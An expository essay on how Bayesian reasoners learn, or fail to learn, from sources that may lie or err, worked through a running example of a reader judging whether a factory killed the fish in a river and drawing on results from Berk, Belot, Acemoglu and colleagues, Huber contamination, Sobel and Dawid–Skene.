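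A question is *identifiable* when each possible answer would produce a different long-run pattern of evidence. This is the condition p(· | x) ≠ p(· | x′) in Doob's theorem, and it makes D greater than zero in Savage's proof. The factory's guilt isn't identifiable from the source's record, because the expected share of accusations is the same in the first and last rows of the table. D between these two accounts is zero, so even infinitely many reports would leave their relative odds unchanged. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives a plainer example, in which someone who hears only the results of a series of coin tosses can learn whether the coin favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

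Sometimes another person's evidence solves the problem. Rahimian and Jadbabaie consider people who can't distinguish certain possibilities using only their own observations but could by pooling them. Someone who had checked the source's claims about other rivers could tell both readers which kind of source he is. Without such help, even slight uncertainty about what the reports mean can leave two people in permanent disagreement, as Acemoglu and colleagues prove.

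### When the truth is not among the options

All these results assume that the reasoner gave some probability to the process that actually produces her evidence. Robert Berk studied what happens when she didn't, in a paper of 1966. Let r(x) be the true probability of each report, and let p₁ and p₂ be two accounts she takes seriously, both of them wrong. On average, each new report changes the log-odds of p₁ against p₂ by

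Σ r(x) · log₂[p₁(x) / p₂(x)] = D(r, p₂) − D(r, p₁), where D(r, p) = Σ r(x) · log₂[r(x) / p(x)]

D(r, p) measures, in bits per report, how far an account p is from the truth. The reasoner's belief therefore moves toward the account with the smaller D, and she becomes certain of the wrong account that is closest to the truth.

If two wrong accounts are equally close to the truth, her belief may never settle, a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues mention in their summary of Berk's theorem. Suppose the reader is sure that a source is right 70% of the time, but he actually tosses a fair coin to decide what to report. Each report moves her belief 1.2 bits, with an equal chance of either direction. After a hundred reports she will typically be about 12 bits from where she began, at odds of thousands to one for or against the factory. She will swing between near certainty of guilt and near certainty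 of innocence forever. She expected her belief to settle because she gave this outcome zero probability.

Now suppose the factory is guilty, and it has never occurred to the reader that a source might lie. She treats every report as coming from an independent source who is right 70% of the time. Some of her sources fit that description, but the rest are liars who always deny that the factory did it. If 20% of her sources are liars, 56% of the reports will be accusations. She will still reach the truth, but at an average of 0.15 bits per report, compared with 0.49 if there were no liars. If 40% are liars, only 42% of the reports will be accusations. This is closer to the 30% she expects if the factory is innocent than to the 70% she expects if it is guilty, so she moves toward innocence at an average of 0.2 bits per report. After a hundred reports, she will typically give odds of hundreds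 of thousands to one in favour of the wrong answer. She moves toward the wrong answer whenever liars make up more than two sevenths of her sources, or about 29%.

After a thousand reports, she should have seen about 300 accusations under innocence or about 700 under guilt, but she has seen about 420. That is a clue that something is wrong, but Bayes' rule only lets her compare the accounts she started with, and innocence still fits better than guilt. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Bayesians in the standard model put such a mismatch down to chance, however unlikely it is and however large the sample.

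A little prior suspicion would have prevented her error. Suppose she had thought there was one chance in a thousand that 40% of her sources always deny. A guilty factory with that many liars would produce 42% accusations, exactly the share she sees. Each report would favor this explanation over an innocent factory with no liars by about 0.047 bits on average, so the two would become equally probable after about 210 reports, and the true one would then become more probable. She would reach the truth with near certainty, though later than she might have.

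This works partly because she considered only liars who deny. If the factory were innocent and 17% of the sources always accused it, the share of accusations would also be about 42%. If she allows for both kinds of liar, in any proportion, the possibilities she considers now include the truth, but she can't identify it from the share of accusations.

### How common failure is

A prior is open-minded if it gives some probability, however small, to every region of the possibilities. David Freedman showed in the 1960s, in results Belot describes, that whether such a prior is enough to lead a reasoner to the truth depends on how many different observations there could be. When the number is finite, as with accusations and denials, the prior leads to the truth about how often each kind of observation occurs.

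When there are infinitely many possible observations, an open-minded reasoner can become certain of a false account of how often each one occurs. For any true account and any false one, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true account and still leads her to become certain of the false one. Acemoglu and colleagues trace this failure to very rare observations. Two accounts can be almost identical on common observations but differ greatly on the rarest ones, and her final belief may depend on those.

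Freedman also proved that the typical prior is open-minded in this sense but fails for typical truths. "Typical" is defined here by a game in which two players take turns narrowing down a space of possibilities, each choosing a smaller region inside the last one. A property is typical if the player who moves second can make sure that whatever remains at the end has it.

The economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico reached an equally negative result about agreement in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997). They imagined drawing two people at random and showing them the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very permissive definition of a random draw, there is no chance that the two will come to agree even about the next digit. Almost surely, each is certain that the sequence belongs to a set that the other considers impossible.

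These results cover all the priors that mathematics allows, and hardly any of those resemble what a person believes. Two readers who argue about the factory already agree about chemistry, rivers and roughly how often people make mistakes. Miller and Sanchirico argue that theories of learning need substantive assumptions about what people believe, based on evidence about human behaviour, not that people can never agree. Nielsen and Stewart study a milder departure from the Blackwell–Dubins condition and find that a Bayesian must then be certain that the two people will either reach consensus or polarise. So whether shared evidence leads people to agree, as Savage hoped, depends heavily on what they agreed on beforehand.

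### Belot's objection

In "Bayesian Orgulity" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians, because a Bayesian has to be certain of her own success even on problems where failure is typical.

His main example is an endless sequence of zeros and ones that someone reveals one digit at a time. The Bayesian has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, but any finite string of digits could begin either a periodic sequence or one that isn't. Suppose she is open-minded in the strong sense that, whatever she has seen, some further digits would bring her confidence that the sequence is periodic to at least 50% and others would take it below 50%. Then the person revealing the digits can make her change her mind infinitely often by repeating a pattern until she reaches 50%, breaking it until she drops below 50%, and then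 starting to repeat again. Such sequences are typical in the technical sense, because if two players take turns adding digits, the second can make her change her mind on every turn. Yet her prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which she fails.

Belot grants that other methods do no better on this problem, but he objects that a Bayesian can't even admit to herself that she might fail. It seems reasonable to choose a method as the best available while thinking that it may still fail, but a Bayesian can't think this and remain coherent. He makes a similar point about weather forecasts. If it snows whenever a forecaster gives snow less than a 50% chance and stays dry whenever she gives it 50% or more, her calibration will be terrible, yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain that no such pattern will continue forever.

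Belot argues that a Bayesian can't dismiss the sequences that defeat her as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, because observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about which sequence she is seeing. He also argues that rationality permits open-minded priors here. An astronomer might suspect that the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion is chaotic but still allow that it is periodic in some very complicated way. It would be odd if rationality required her to think that some finite set of observations could settle the matter for good.

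Huttegger answers that someone who had made every observation would know whether any claim about observations was true, so convergence on such claims is a minimal requirement for learning from experience and no sign of arrogance. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry about arrogance largely goes away if the theorem is understood in terms of a large but finite number of observations. The reasoner then expects that enough observations will very probably bring her close to the truth, which is a much less boastful claim, though she still judges this by her own beliefs.

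Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up the theorem's assumption of countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, someone could be certain that a whole number will come up while giving each number a probability of zero. Elga argues that Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that they will converge on the truth. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, extend his reply by describing priors without countable additivity that give positive probability to every typical set of failures.

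Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, think the drawbacks of this kind of modesty are too great. They distinguish a belief that never settles from one that approaches certainty in a falsehood, which they call deceptive. Growing certainty feels the same whether the belief is true or false. They show that some of the priors that count as modest in the recent debate give a positive probability to approaching certainty in a falsehood. It is hard to call such a prior modest, since a person who holds it admits beforehand that she may become certain of something false, and then treats her certainty as knowledge when it comes.

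Belot's examples pose little threat to the reader by the river. She has only two answers to choose between, and she will reach the truth if she considers a finite number of possible accounts of her sources, gives each some probability, and can identify the answer from the sources' reports, as long as one of those accounts is correct. Her certainty of success is a problem for a simpler reason. If she has never considered that a source might lie, she will be sure that enough reading will bring her to the truth, even if 40% of her sources are liars and more reading would only make her more confident that a guilty factory was innocent.

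## Whether deception slows learning or stops it

A reader who knows how common liars are is much safer than one who has never thought of them. Suppose she knows that 40% of her sources always deny that the factory killed the fish and that the rest are independent and right 70% of the time, but not which sources are which. She then expects 42% of reports to be accusations if the factory is guilty and 18% if it is innocent. If it is guilty, each report gives her an average of 0.22 bits of evidence for its guilt, so she reaches odds of 99 to 1 after about 30 reports. If 90% of her sources always denied it, she would expect 7% of reports to be accusations if the factory is guilty and 3% if it is innocent, and she would need about 230 reports to reach the same odds.

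Even when a large majority of sources lie, a reasoner who knows how the liars behave still learns, only more slowly. If she is unsure how they behave, she can stop learning altogether.

### When she knows how often reports are false

Suppose each report is independent and has a known probability q of being false, where q is below one half. It doesn't matter whether the false reports are lies or mistakes. A true report adds log₂((1 − q)/q) bits in favour of the truth, and a false one subtracts the same amount. The rate of learning is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

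(1 − q)·log₂((1 − q)/q) − q·log₂((1 − q)/q) = (1 − 2q)·log₂((1 − q)/q)

The first factor on the right, 1 − 2q, is the margin by which true reports outnumber false ones. The second is the number of bits in a single report. Both shrink toward zero as q approaches one half, so the rate falls faster than either. If reports are right with probability ½ + d, and d is small, the rate is about 11.5d² bits, so halving d quadruples the number of reports the reader needs.

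Odds of 99 to 1 are 6.6 bits. Dividing 6.6 by the rate gives the number of reports that supply that much evidence on average.

| Chance that a report is false | Bits per report | Reports for 99 to 1 | Average total after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 3 | 254 bits |
| 30% | 0.49 | 14 | 49 bits |
| 40% | 0.12 | 57 | 12 bits |
| 45% | 0.029 | 229 | 2.9 bits |
| 49% | 0.0012 | 5,700 | 0.12 bits |

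A particular reader may need many more reports than average. If 40% of reports are false, someone who reads 57 of them still has about a 6% chance of having seen more false reports than true ones.

Under a deadline, slow learning acts like a limit on what can be learned. Suppose the town will vote in a year on whether to close the factory, and the reader has time for 100 reports before then. If 49% of reports are false, she would need 57 years to collect 6.6 bits of evidence. After one year, there is about a two in three chance that her belief will be between 40% and 60%, so a final belief of 50% would not mean her method was bad. She is only short of reports. Reading for longer or sharing the work with other people could bring her closer to the truth, whereas neither would help if she had reached a ceiling.

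### One author who may be a liar

Now suppose she can read only one author, who reports on the river indefinitely. At the start, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the factory is guilty. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the author is honest, in which case each report is right with probability 70%, and a 20% chance that he is a liar, in which case each report is right with probability 30%. Over the years, 70% of his reports accuse the factory.

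As with the source who was either usually right or usually wrong, two explanations fit the author's record equally well. She began by giving a guilty factory and an honest author a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and an innocent factory and a lying author 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. No record can change these 4 to 1 odds. She can eventually rule out the other two combinations, because they would produce mostly denials, so her belief in the factory's guilt settles permanently at 80%.

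If accusations outnumber denials by k, her exact belief is

P(guilty) = 0.2 + 0.6 × (7/3)ᵏ / ((7/3)ᵏ + 1)

This gives 62% when accusations lead by one, 76% when they lead by three and 79% when they lead by five. An honest author writing about a guilty factory needs about a dozen reports on average to build a lead of five. After that, she learns almost nothing more from him, however many reports he writes.

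Her ceiling is 80% because that was her initial trust in the author, and his reports on the river can't change that trust. She could raise it by checking what he says about other matters. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) mentions the same pair of reliabilities, 70% and 30%, as enough to prevent a reasoner from ever learning the truth.

A ceiling on her confidence also reduces how much her belief should move. Because she will finish at 80% or 20%, her uncertainty will fall only from 0.25 to 0.16, so she should expect movement of 0.09, compared with 0.25 if the reports were certain to settle the question. When her trust in the author is t, the expected movement is (t − ½)². For an author she trusts 60%, that is only 0.01, so a reader whose belief barely changes in a year of such reading may be reasoning correctly.

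The same proportion of liars does much less harm when she can read many authors. If she reads one report from each author, and each independently has an 80% chance of being honest, a report is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. She then learns an average of 0.17 bits per report and needs about 39 reports to reach odds of 99 to 1. If she instead reads each author at length, each provides 2 bits of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. She then gains an average of 1.2 bits per author, so six authors are enough to reach the same odds.

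This works only if each author's honesty is independent of the others'. Suppose the 20% is the chance that somebody has paid every author on the list to lie. Then either all of them are honest or none of them is, and she is back at the 80% ceiling however many she reads.

One could object that the example is contrived, since the liar has to be wrong exactly as often as an honest author is right. If he were right 40% of the time, he would accuse an innocent factory in 60% of his reports, while an honest author would accuse a guilty one in 70%. About 150 reports from an honest author would then move her odds from 4 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the liar's dishonesty would only slow her learning.

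But a liar who understands his audience has good reason to match the honest pattern. In a 2006 paper, Acemoglu and his coauthors model a news outlet that may be honest or biased toward either answer. A biased outlet that published only accusations would give itself away. In the model's equilibrium, where the outlet and its audience each respond as well as they can to the other, a biased outlet publishes the mixture of reports that an honest one would publish if the facts were as the biased outlet wishes. If 80% of outlets are honest and 10% are biased each way, the model's formula implies that an audience that starts at 50% can reach at most 90%. This ceiling is above 80% because an outlet biased toward guilt gives the right impression when the factory is guilty, whereas the lying author misleads whatever the facts are.

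### When a source's reliability could be anything

Readers are rarely sure that a source has one of two known reliabilities. In their 2016 paper on the fragility of agreement, Acemoglu and colleagues let reliability take any value and ask where belief ends up. Let ρ be the long-run share of reports that accuse the factory. Before reading anything, the reader has a view about which values of ρ are likely if the factory is guilty, which she can express as a probability density f_G(ρ), and another view about which are likely if it is innocent, f_I(ρ). Unlimited reports tell her ρ exactly, and her belief approaches

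final odds of guilt = prior odds × f_G(ρ) / f_I(ρ)

An endless record therefore amounts to a single piece of evidence, the observed share. If both densities at that share are finite and above zero, its likelihood ratio is finite.

Suppose her densities are f_G(ρ) = 2ρ and f_I(ρ) = 2(1 − ρ). She expects more accusations against a guilty factory than against an innocent one, but she rules nothing out, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that the source is wrong more often than right. If 70% of an infinite series of reports accuse the factory, the ratio of densities is 0.7/0.3, and her probability that the factory is guilty rises from 50% to 70%. A single accusation from a source she knew to be right 70% of the time would have raised it by the same amount.

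The reasoner can use the formula to find out whether deception slows her learning or stops it. She supposes that she knows the exact long-run share of accusations, and asks whether she would then know the answer. If so, more reports of the same kind will eventually lead her to it, but otherwise no number of them will.

The 2006 paper proves that a reader who is certain her source is right more than half the time will learn the truth, even if she has no idea whether his reliability is 51% or 99%. In the long run, most of his reports will then be accusations only if the factory is guilty. The ceiling appears when she gives some probability to his being wrong more often than right.

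The ceiling on her confidence depends on how much probability she gives that possibility. If f_G(ρ) is 10,000 times f_I(ρ) at the share she observes, she can go from even odds to 99.99%, which is close enough to certainty for most purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as her doubt about the source's reliability approaches zero, she becomes nearly certain that she will end up close to the truth. Their main result is that two such readers may still not be nearly certain that they will end up agreeing with each other.

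In one example, the first reader is 99% sure that a source's reliability is within a tenth of a percentage point of 70%, and the second is 99% sure that it is within a tenth of a point of 71%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every reliability from 0 to 100%. The first reader starts out believing there is a two in three chance that the factory is guilty, and the second believes the chance is one in three.

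Suppose 70% of the reports accuse the factory. After 10,000 reports, both readers are more than 99% sure that it is guilty. But the second reader expected 71%, and the one-point difference becomes harder to explain by chance as the reports accumulate. After 50,000, she has mostly concluded that she was wrong about the source and that his reliability could have been anything. If so, a 70% share of accusations is as likely from an innocent factory as from a guilty one, so her belief in its guilt has fallen below 40%. If she keeps reading, it goes back to one in three. Before they started, each reader was about 99% sure of learning the truth, and just as sure that the other would not.

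Acemoglu and colleagues prove that something like this can happen near every standard model, in which readers know exactly how reliable their sources are. Even a tiny amount of doubt about that reliability can be distributed in a way that makes both readers nearly certain of a large and permanent disagreement. The proof doesn't show that every small doubt has this effect, and it concerns the very long run. They also prove that if the doubt is small enough, the readers will very probably go through a stretch of close agreement, as long as one likes, before they diverge again. Someone who will read only 10,000 reports in her life may never reach the point where the disagreement returns.

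Whether deception slows learning or stops it depends on how probable each reader thinks a large mistake is compared with a small one. Suppose two readers both start at 50% on the factory's guilt. One expects a reliable source to be right 60% of the time, the other expects 70%, and 60% of the reports accuse the factory. The second reader must have made a mistake. She was wrong by 10 points if the factory is guilty and by 30 points if it is innocent, because she would then have expected only 30% of the reports to accuse it.

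If her doubt follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, she thinks the larger mistake is more than 10⁴³ times less probable than the smaller, and she will be as sure of the factory's guilt as the first reader. Such a curve has *thin tails*. With *thick tails*, the probability of a mistake falls only as a power of its size. If it falls as the square, a mistake three times as large is only nine times less probable, and she ends at 90% while the first reader becomes almost certain. Making her more confident in her original guess doesn't help, because that lowers the probability of both mistakes in the same proportion.

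Thick tails can arise in ordinary ways. If a reader's doubt would follow a normal curve but she is unsure how wide the curve should be, the result can be a t-distribution, which has thick tails. So a reader who doubts her own margin of error has some reason to expect lasting disagreement with people who started from different guesses.

All these results depend on giving some probability to the possibility that accusations are evidence of innocence, so that one more could make the factory look less guilty. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption, which may seem perverse, with the example of a university president who has to approve a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of the department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers in it would impress her more than three, but two thousand would make her begin to doubt what she had heard about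 the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests that a country has a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests that the measurements are wrong.

These examples make a good case against ruling the possibility out, but they don't show how much probability it deserves. For a source with a long and well-tested record, that might be very little. The paper's other argument still applies if the probability is small. A model may treat a small probability as zero only if this leads to similar results, and sometimes it changes the result for agreement between readers.

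### When an adversary places some of the evidence

The readers so far have had opinions about how a liar behaves. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad, does without them. Its standard model dates from Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. As *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) defines it, each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution the reader wants to learn about, ε is the fraction of contaminated data, and Q can be anything at all. An adversary who knows the truth and the reader's method may choose Q to do the most damage.

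Suppose a reasoner wants to know what share of water samples from a river exceed the legal limit, and an adversary has supplied 10% of the samples in the archive. Half of the archive's samples exceed the limit. If all the adversary's samples do, the true share is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If none of them do, it is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Sampling error adds about 5 points of uncertainty in either direction with a hundred samples and half a point with ten thousand, but the range from 44% to 56% would remain even if the archive were infinite.

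The same thing happens in harder problems. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) proves a lower limit on the squared error of any method for estimating an unknown curve. Part of the limit shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the rest is proportional to ε² and stays constant. Huber's adversary is fairly weak, since it can't selectively replace the most informative honest observations. The limits proved in *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* apply to stronger adversaries too.

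For a question with two answers, deception can stop learning only if the share of deceptive reports exceeds a threshold. Suppose honest reports on the factory are right 70% of the time. An adversary who controls 20% of all reports can make the share that accuse a guilty factory anything from 56% to 76%. For an innocent factory, he can make it anything from 24% to 44%. These ranges don't overlap, so a reader who knows that he controls no more than 20% will eventually learn the truth whatever he does. In the worst case she has to distinguish 56% from 44%, which takes about 160 reports, compared with 14 if all the sources were honest.

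If he controls 40% of reports, the share accusing the factory can range from 42% to 82% if it is guilty and from 18% to 58% if it is innocent. He can therefore make exactly half the reports accuse the factory in either case, and no amount of reading will reveal whether it is guilty. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can make two possibilities indistinguishable when no event's probability differs between them by more than ε/(1 − ε). Here the largest difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so he needs to control at least two sevenths of reports, or about 29%. If honest reports were always right, he would need half.

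Above the threshold, a Bayesian reader would still reach some probability, because she has a prior about what the adversary is likely to do. But her conclusion would then depend on that prior, and the reports could not correct it.

### When reports pass through many hands

The reader by the river may hear a witness's account only after a dozen people have repeated it. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies what she can learn from such chains. At each step, an accusation turns into a denial with probability μ₁₀ and a denial into an accusation with probability μ₀₁, both below one half. Some changes may be misunderstandings and others deliberate, but only their average frequency matters. The witness's own observation counts as the first step and is subject to the same errors.

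Let M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀. After T steps, the probability that the reader hears an accusation is exactly Mᵀ higher for a guilty factory than for an innocent one. Suppose both kinds of error happen 10% of the time, so M is 0.8. After ten steps a message is right 55.4% of the time, and by the rate formula the reader needs about 200 independent chains to reach odds of 99 to 1. After twenty steps it is right 50.6% of the time, and she needs about 17,000. If no messages get lost, the number of chains she needs grows in proportion to 1/M²ᵀ. A reader who knows the error rates and has enough chains can still always learn the truth.

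Now suppose she is slightly unsure of the error rates. She hears from an unlimited number of twenty-step chains, and 50.6% of the messages are accusations. She should hear that share if the factory is guilty and both errors happen 10% of the time, but also if the factory is innocent, accusations turn into denials 10% of the time, and denials turn into accusations 10.45% of the time. To tell these cases apart, she would have to know the error rates to within less than half a percentage point.

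Jackson and colleagues prove that if her uncertainty about the ratio of the two error rates covers a continuous range, however narrow, her belief returns to her prior as the chains get longer, no matter how many chains she has. For chains of a fixed length, she can still learn something if her uncertainty is small enough, and she may learn a great deal if the chains are also short. For example, after a single step, she could hear 90% accusations about an innocent factory only if people turned most denials into accusations, which the model rules out.

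Counting messages doesn't solve her problem either. People may pass on accusations more readily than denials, so the number of messages that reach her is evidence about what the witnesses saw. If she knew the error rates and had enough chains, she could learn the truth from the count alone. But over a long chain, a tiny change in the error rates affects the number of surviving messages more than the factory's guilt does, so her uncertainty about those rates still keeps her from learning the truth.

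Two careful readers with the same prior can therefore disagree indefinitely because one is closer to the witnesses. A chemist who talks to the people who took the samples may become nearly certain, while someone across the county who hears thousands of retold accounts should hardly change her mind. The second reader would benefit from knowing how many people each account had passed through. If she could compare many accounts that had passed through five people with many that had passed through six, she could learn something about how often a retelling changes the story and use that to work back toward what the witnesses said.

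## Learning which sources are honest

If a reader gives odds of 4 to 1 that an author is honest, his writing about the river can't raise her confidence above 80%, because it doesn't change those odds. She can revise them by checking what he has written on other matters. Suppose he has also named the cause of ten other fish kills, and she can find out what happened in each case. An honest author is right 70% of the time and a liar is right 30% of the time, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that he is honest by 7/3, and each error divides them by 7/3.

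She finds that he got seven right. The three errors cancel three of the correct answers, which leaves a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The odds that he is honest rise to about 119 to 1, and the ceiling on what she can learn from him about the river rises from 80% to 99%. An honest author has about a 20% chance of getting only six right, which would put the ceiling at 96%, and a 10% chance of getting five, which would leave it at 80%.

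*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this an *outcome-based* way of judging a source, and notes that it treats the final outcome as certain, though one can always ask what justifies that certainty. But an imperfect check still works. If the reader's own findings about the ten cases were right only 90% of the time, an honest author would agree with them 66% of the time and a liar 34%. Seven agreements in ten would then give a ratio of about 14, and a ceiling of 98%.

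A good record is equally likely from an honest author and from one who lies only about the river, so if every liar were that careful, her ceiling would stay at 80%. Suppose she thinks half of all liars are this careful. She starts with an 80% chance that the author is honest, 10% that he is a careless liar and 10% that he is a careful one. Checking can eventually rule out the careless liar, but it can't change the 8 to 1 odds that he is honest rather than a careful liar, so her ceiling rises only to 89%.

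To catch a careful liar, she needs to check claims that he didn't expect anyone to check, such as a statement he made before the company's archive opened. Random checks also work if he has to write before he knows which claims she will check. If she can check one claim in ten, and a liar would keep lying at his usual rate, an honest author needs to write about 95 reports on average before she puts the odds that he is honest at 99 to 1.

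### Liars who build a reputation

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why a liar might tell the truth for years. In his model, someone makes a series of decisions of varying importance, relying on an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. The informant knows the facts, so a single lie exposes him as an enemy and ends his influence. An enemy therefore tells the truth while little is at stake, and lies once the gain outweighs the loss of his reputation.

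Under these assumptions, a correct answer divides the odds that the author is a friend by the probability that an enemy would have told the truth on that occasion. If an enemy would have told the truth 95% of the time, a correct answer gives 0.07 bits of evidence for friendship. If an enemy would have lied half the time, it gives a full bit, as much as thirteen or fourteen answers of the first kind. So the reader should look for occasions when the author gave something up by telling the truth. If the river is the most important question he will ever write about, she may not find a comparable occasion.

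Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended the idea in 1992 to informants who can make honest mistakes. Their examples were company insiders, financial journalists and market gurus, who can profit by misleading investors. Honest forecasters are sometimes wrong too, so one bad forecast doesn't expose a manipulator, and he can deceive the market repeatedly.

The figures for the river show how honest mistakes can make lies hard to detect. Suppose a liar knows as much as an honest author but reverses one report in five. He is right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for the honest author. When the reader catches an error, the odds that the author is honest fall only from 4 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. If the author is honest, she will need about 230 checks on average to reach odds of 99 to 1. Her deadline may come first, but such a liar also does less harm because most of his reports are sincere.

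### Agreement between sources

Often the reader can't check any of the answers and can only compare her sources with one another. Agreement is strong evidence when the sources are independent. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, adopt a definition of independence that Bovens had used with Erik Olsson in 1999. Once one knows whether a claim is true, the probability that a source will report it must not depend on what the other sources say, or on any other fact. If n equally reliable sources all make the same claim, the reader's confidence in it should be

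a / (a + (1 − a)·xⁿ)

where a is her prior probability, and x is the probability that a source would make the claim if it were false, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were true. If x is 0.1, four witnesses can raise a claim from 1% to 99%. If x is 0.9, so that each is barely better than a coin toss, it takes 88 witnesses.

Reports can also support each other without being identical. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a corpse in Tokyo, on a map divided into 100 equally likely squares. In the first case, one witness places the corpse in squares 41 to 60 and another places it in squares 51 to 70. In the second, the witnesses say 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. Both pairs of reports overlap in ten squares, but the second pair fits together more closely. With x at 0.1, their formula gives a 79% chance that both reports are true in the first case and a 90% chance in the second.

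Agreement between witnesses is also evidence that they are reliable, especially when they agree on a detail that is hard to guess. Suppose the factory has 100 valves, any of which could have leaked, and two workers independently name valve 37. The reader had thought that each worker had a 50% chance of knowing and telling the truth, and would otherwise pick a valve at random. A random pick would rarely match the other worker's answer, so she should now be 98% confident in each worker and 99% confident that valve 37 leaked. If the workers had agreed only on whether any valve leaked, and a worker who didn't know would have tossed a coin, her trust in each would have risen from 50% to just 60%.

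Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone coached all the workers to name the same wrong valve. If two workers agree, this possibility lowers the probability that they are right from 99% to 95%. The probability falls further as more workers agree, to 76% if five all name valve 37 and 10% if ten do. Ten independent workers, each with a 50% chance of knowing, would almost never all agree, so if ten do, they were probably coached.

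### Estimating reliability without the answers

When sources answer many of the same questions, a reasoner can estimate how reliable each source is without knowing any of the correct answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979, for doctors' assessments of patients. The reasoner first guesses the answer to each question from the sources' votes. The reasoner then scores each source against those guesses, works out the answers again with more weight on the sources that scored better, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

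This is less circular than it sounds, because the rates at which sources agree carry information about their reliability. For yes-or-no questions, let m be twice a source's reliability minus 1, so that a perfect source has m = 1 and a coin-tosser has m = 0. If two sources err independently, and are equally reliable whichever answer is true, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = m₁ × m₂

Suppose the first source agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The products m₁m₂, m₁m₃ and m₂m₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives m₁² = 0.64, so m₁ is 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time.

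But m₁ could also be −0.8. If all three sources were habitual liars, with reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, their rates of agreement would be exactly the same. The usual way to choose between the two is to assume that most sources are right more often than not. If most of them are liars, the method reverses every answer.

Liars who coordinate can mislead the method even when they are a minority. Suppose three honest sources are each right 70% of the time, and two liars always agree on the wrong answer. A majority vote of the five is right only when all three honest sources are, which happens 34% of the time. If the method starts from these votes, it will rate the liars as 100% reliable and the honest sources as 30% reliable. Collecting more answers won't correct this, since the true ratings and the reversed ones fit the data equally well. A few questions with known answers would show which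 ratings are right, so checkable claims are valuable even if the reasoner can check only a handful.

### Groups with liars among them

The reader might instead join a group whose members collect evidence of their own and share their opinions. If everyone averages the opinions she hears, a few liars can mislead the whole group. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, study members who update on each new observation and then average their log-odds with their neighbours'. The liars follow the same procedure but misread their own observations on purpose. Everyone ends up certain of the wrong answer if

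Σ over honest members of u·D < Σ over liars of u·L

and certain of the right one if the inequality goes the other way. Here u is a member's influence on the group, D is an honest member's rate of learning, and L is the average number of bits by which a liar pushes toward the wrong answer with each observation.

Suppose a group has five honest members and one liar, all with equal influence, and each makes observations that are right 70% of the time. Each honest member contributes 0.49 bits per observation, so the five contribute 2.4 bits together. The liar reverses his observations and treats each as evidence of 99 to 1, when it is worth only 7 to 3. He contributes about 2.7 bits in the wrong direction, so all six become certain of something false. He doesn't need to know the truth, because his observations usually point to it and he reverses them. Ntemos and colleagues prove that liars who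 know enough about the network and the others' evidence can always find a distortion that works whichever answer is true.

The liar in this example wins by exaggerating, which suggests ignoring extreme opinions. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, analyse rules of this kind against much stronger liars, who know everything about the group, work together and may tell different members different things. In the simplest version, each honest member discards the f highest and f lowest opinions she hears and averages the rest with her own, where f is the largest possible number of liars. Any liar's opinion that remains lies between the opinions of two honest members, so it can't move the average outside the range of honest opinion.

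Su and Vaidya prove that all the honest members will then learn the truth, provided they know f and the group is well enough connected. Trimming in effect cuts some of the links between honest members. Whichever links it cuts, the opinions of one set of honest members must still reach everyone else, directly or through others, and that set's combined evidence must be enough to identify the answer.

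These conditions are demanding. A member who discards three opinions at each end needs at least seven neighbours to have any left. Trimming also discards honest opinions that are extreme for good reasons, such as that of the one chemist who saw the valve open. If she alone has evidence that can identify the answer, the guarantee may not hold. The rule also produces miscalibrated beliefs, because members count all their past observations again in each round. With no liars present, their log-odds grow with the square of the number of rounds, while the evidence grows only in proportion to that number, so they become certain of the truth sooner than their evidence justifies.

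### Judging a source by what one already believes

Most readers simply trust a source more when he says what they already think, and less when he doesn't. Bayes' rule often requires this, though it looks like prejudice. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a witness knows the truth and tells it, and thinks that otherwise he answers by tossing a coin. The witness then makes a claim she had thought 10% likely. Under Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 model, her confidence in the claim should rise to 50%, and her trust in the witness should fall to 44%. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets out the formulas.

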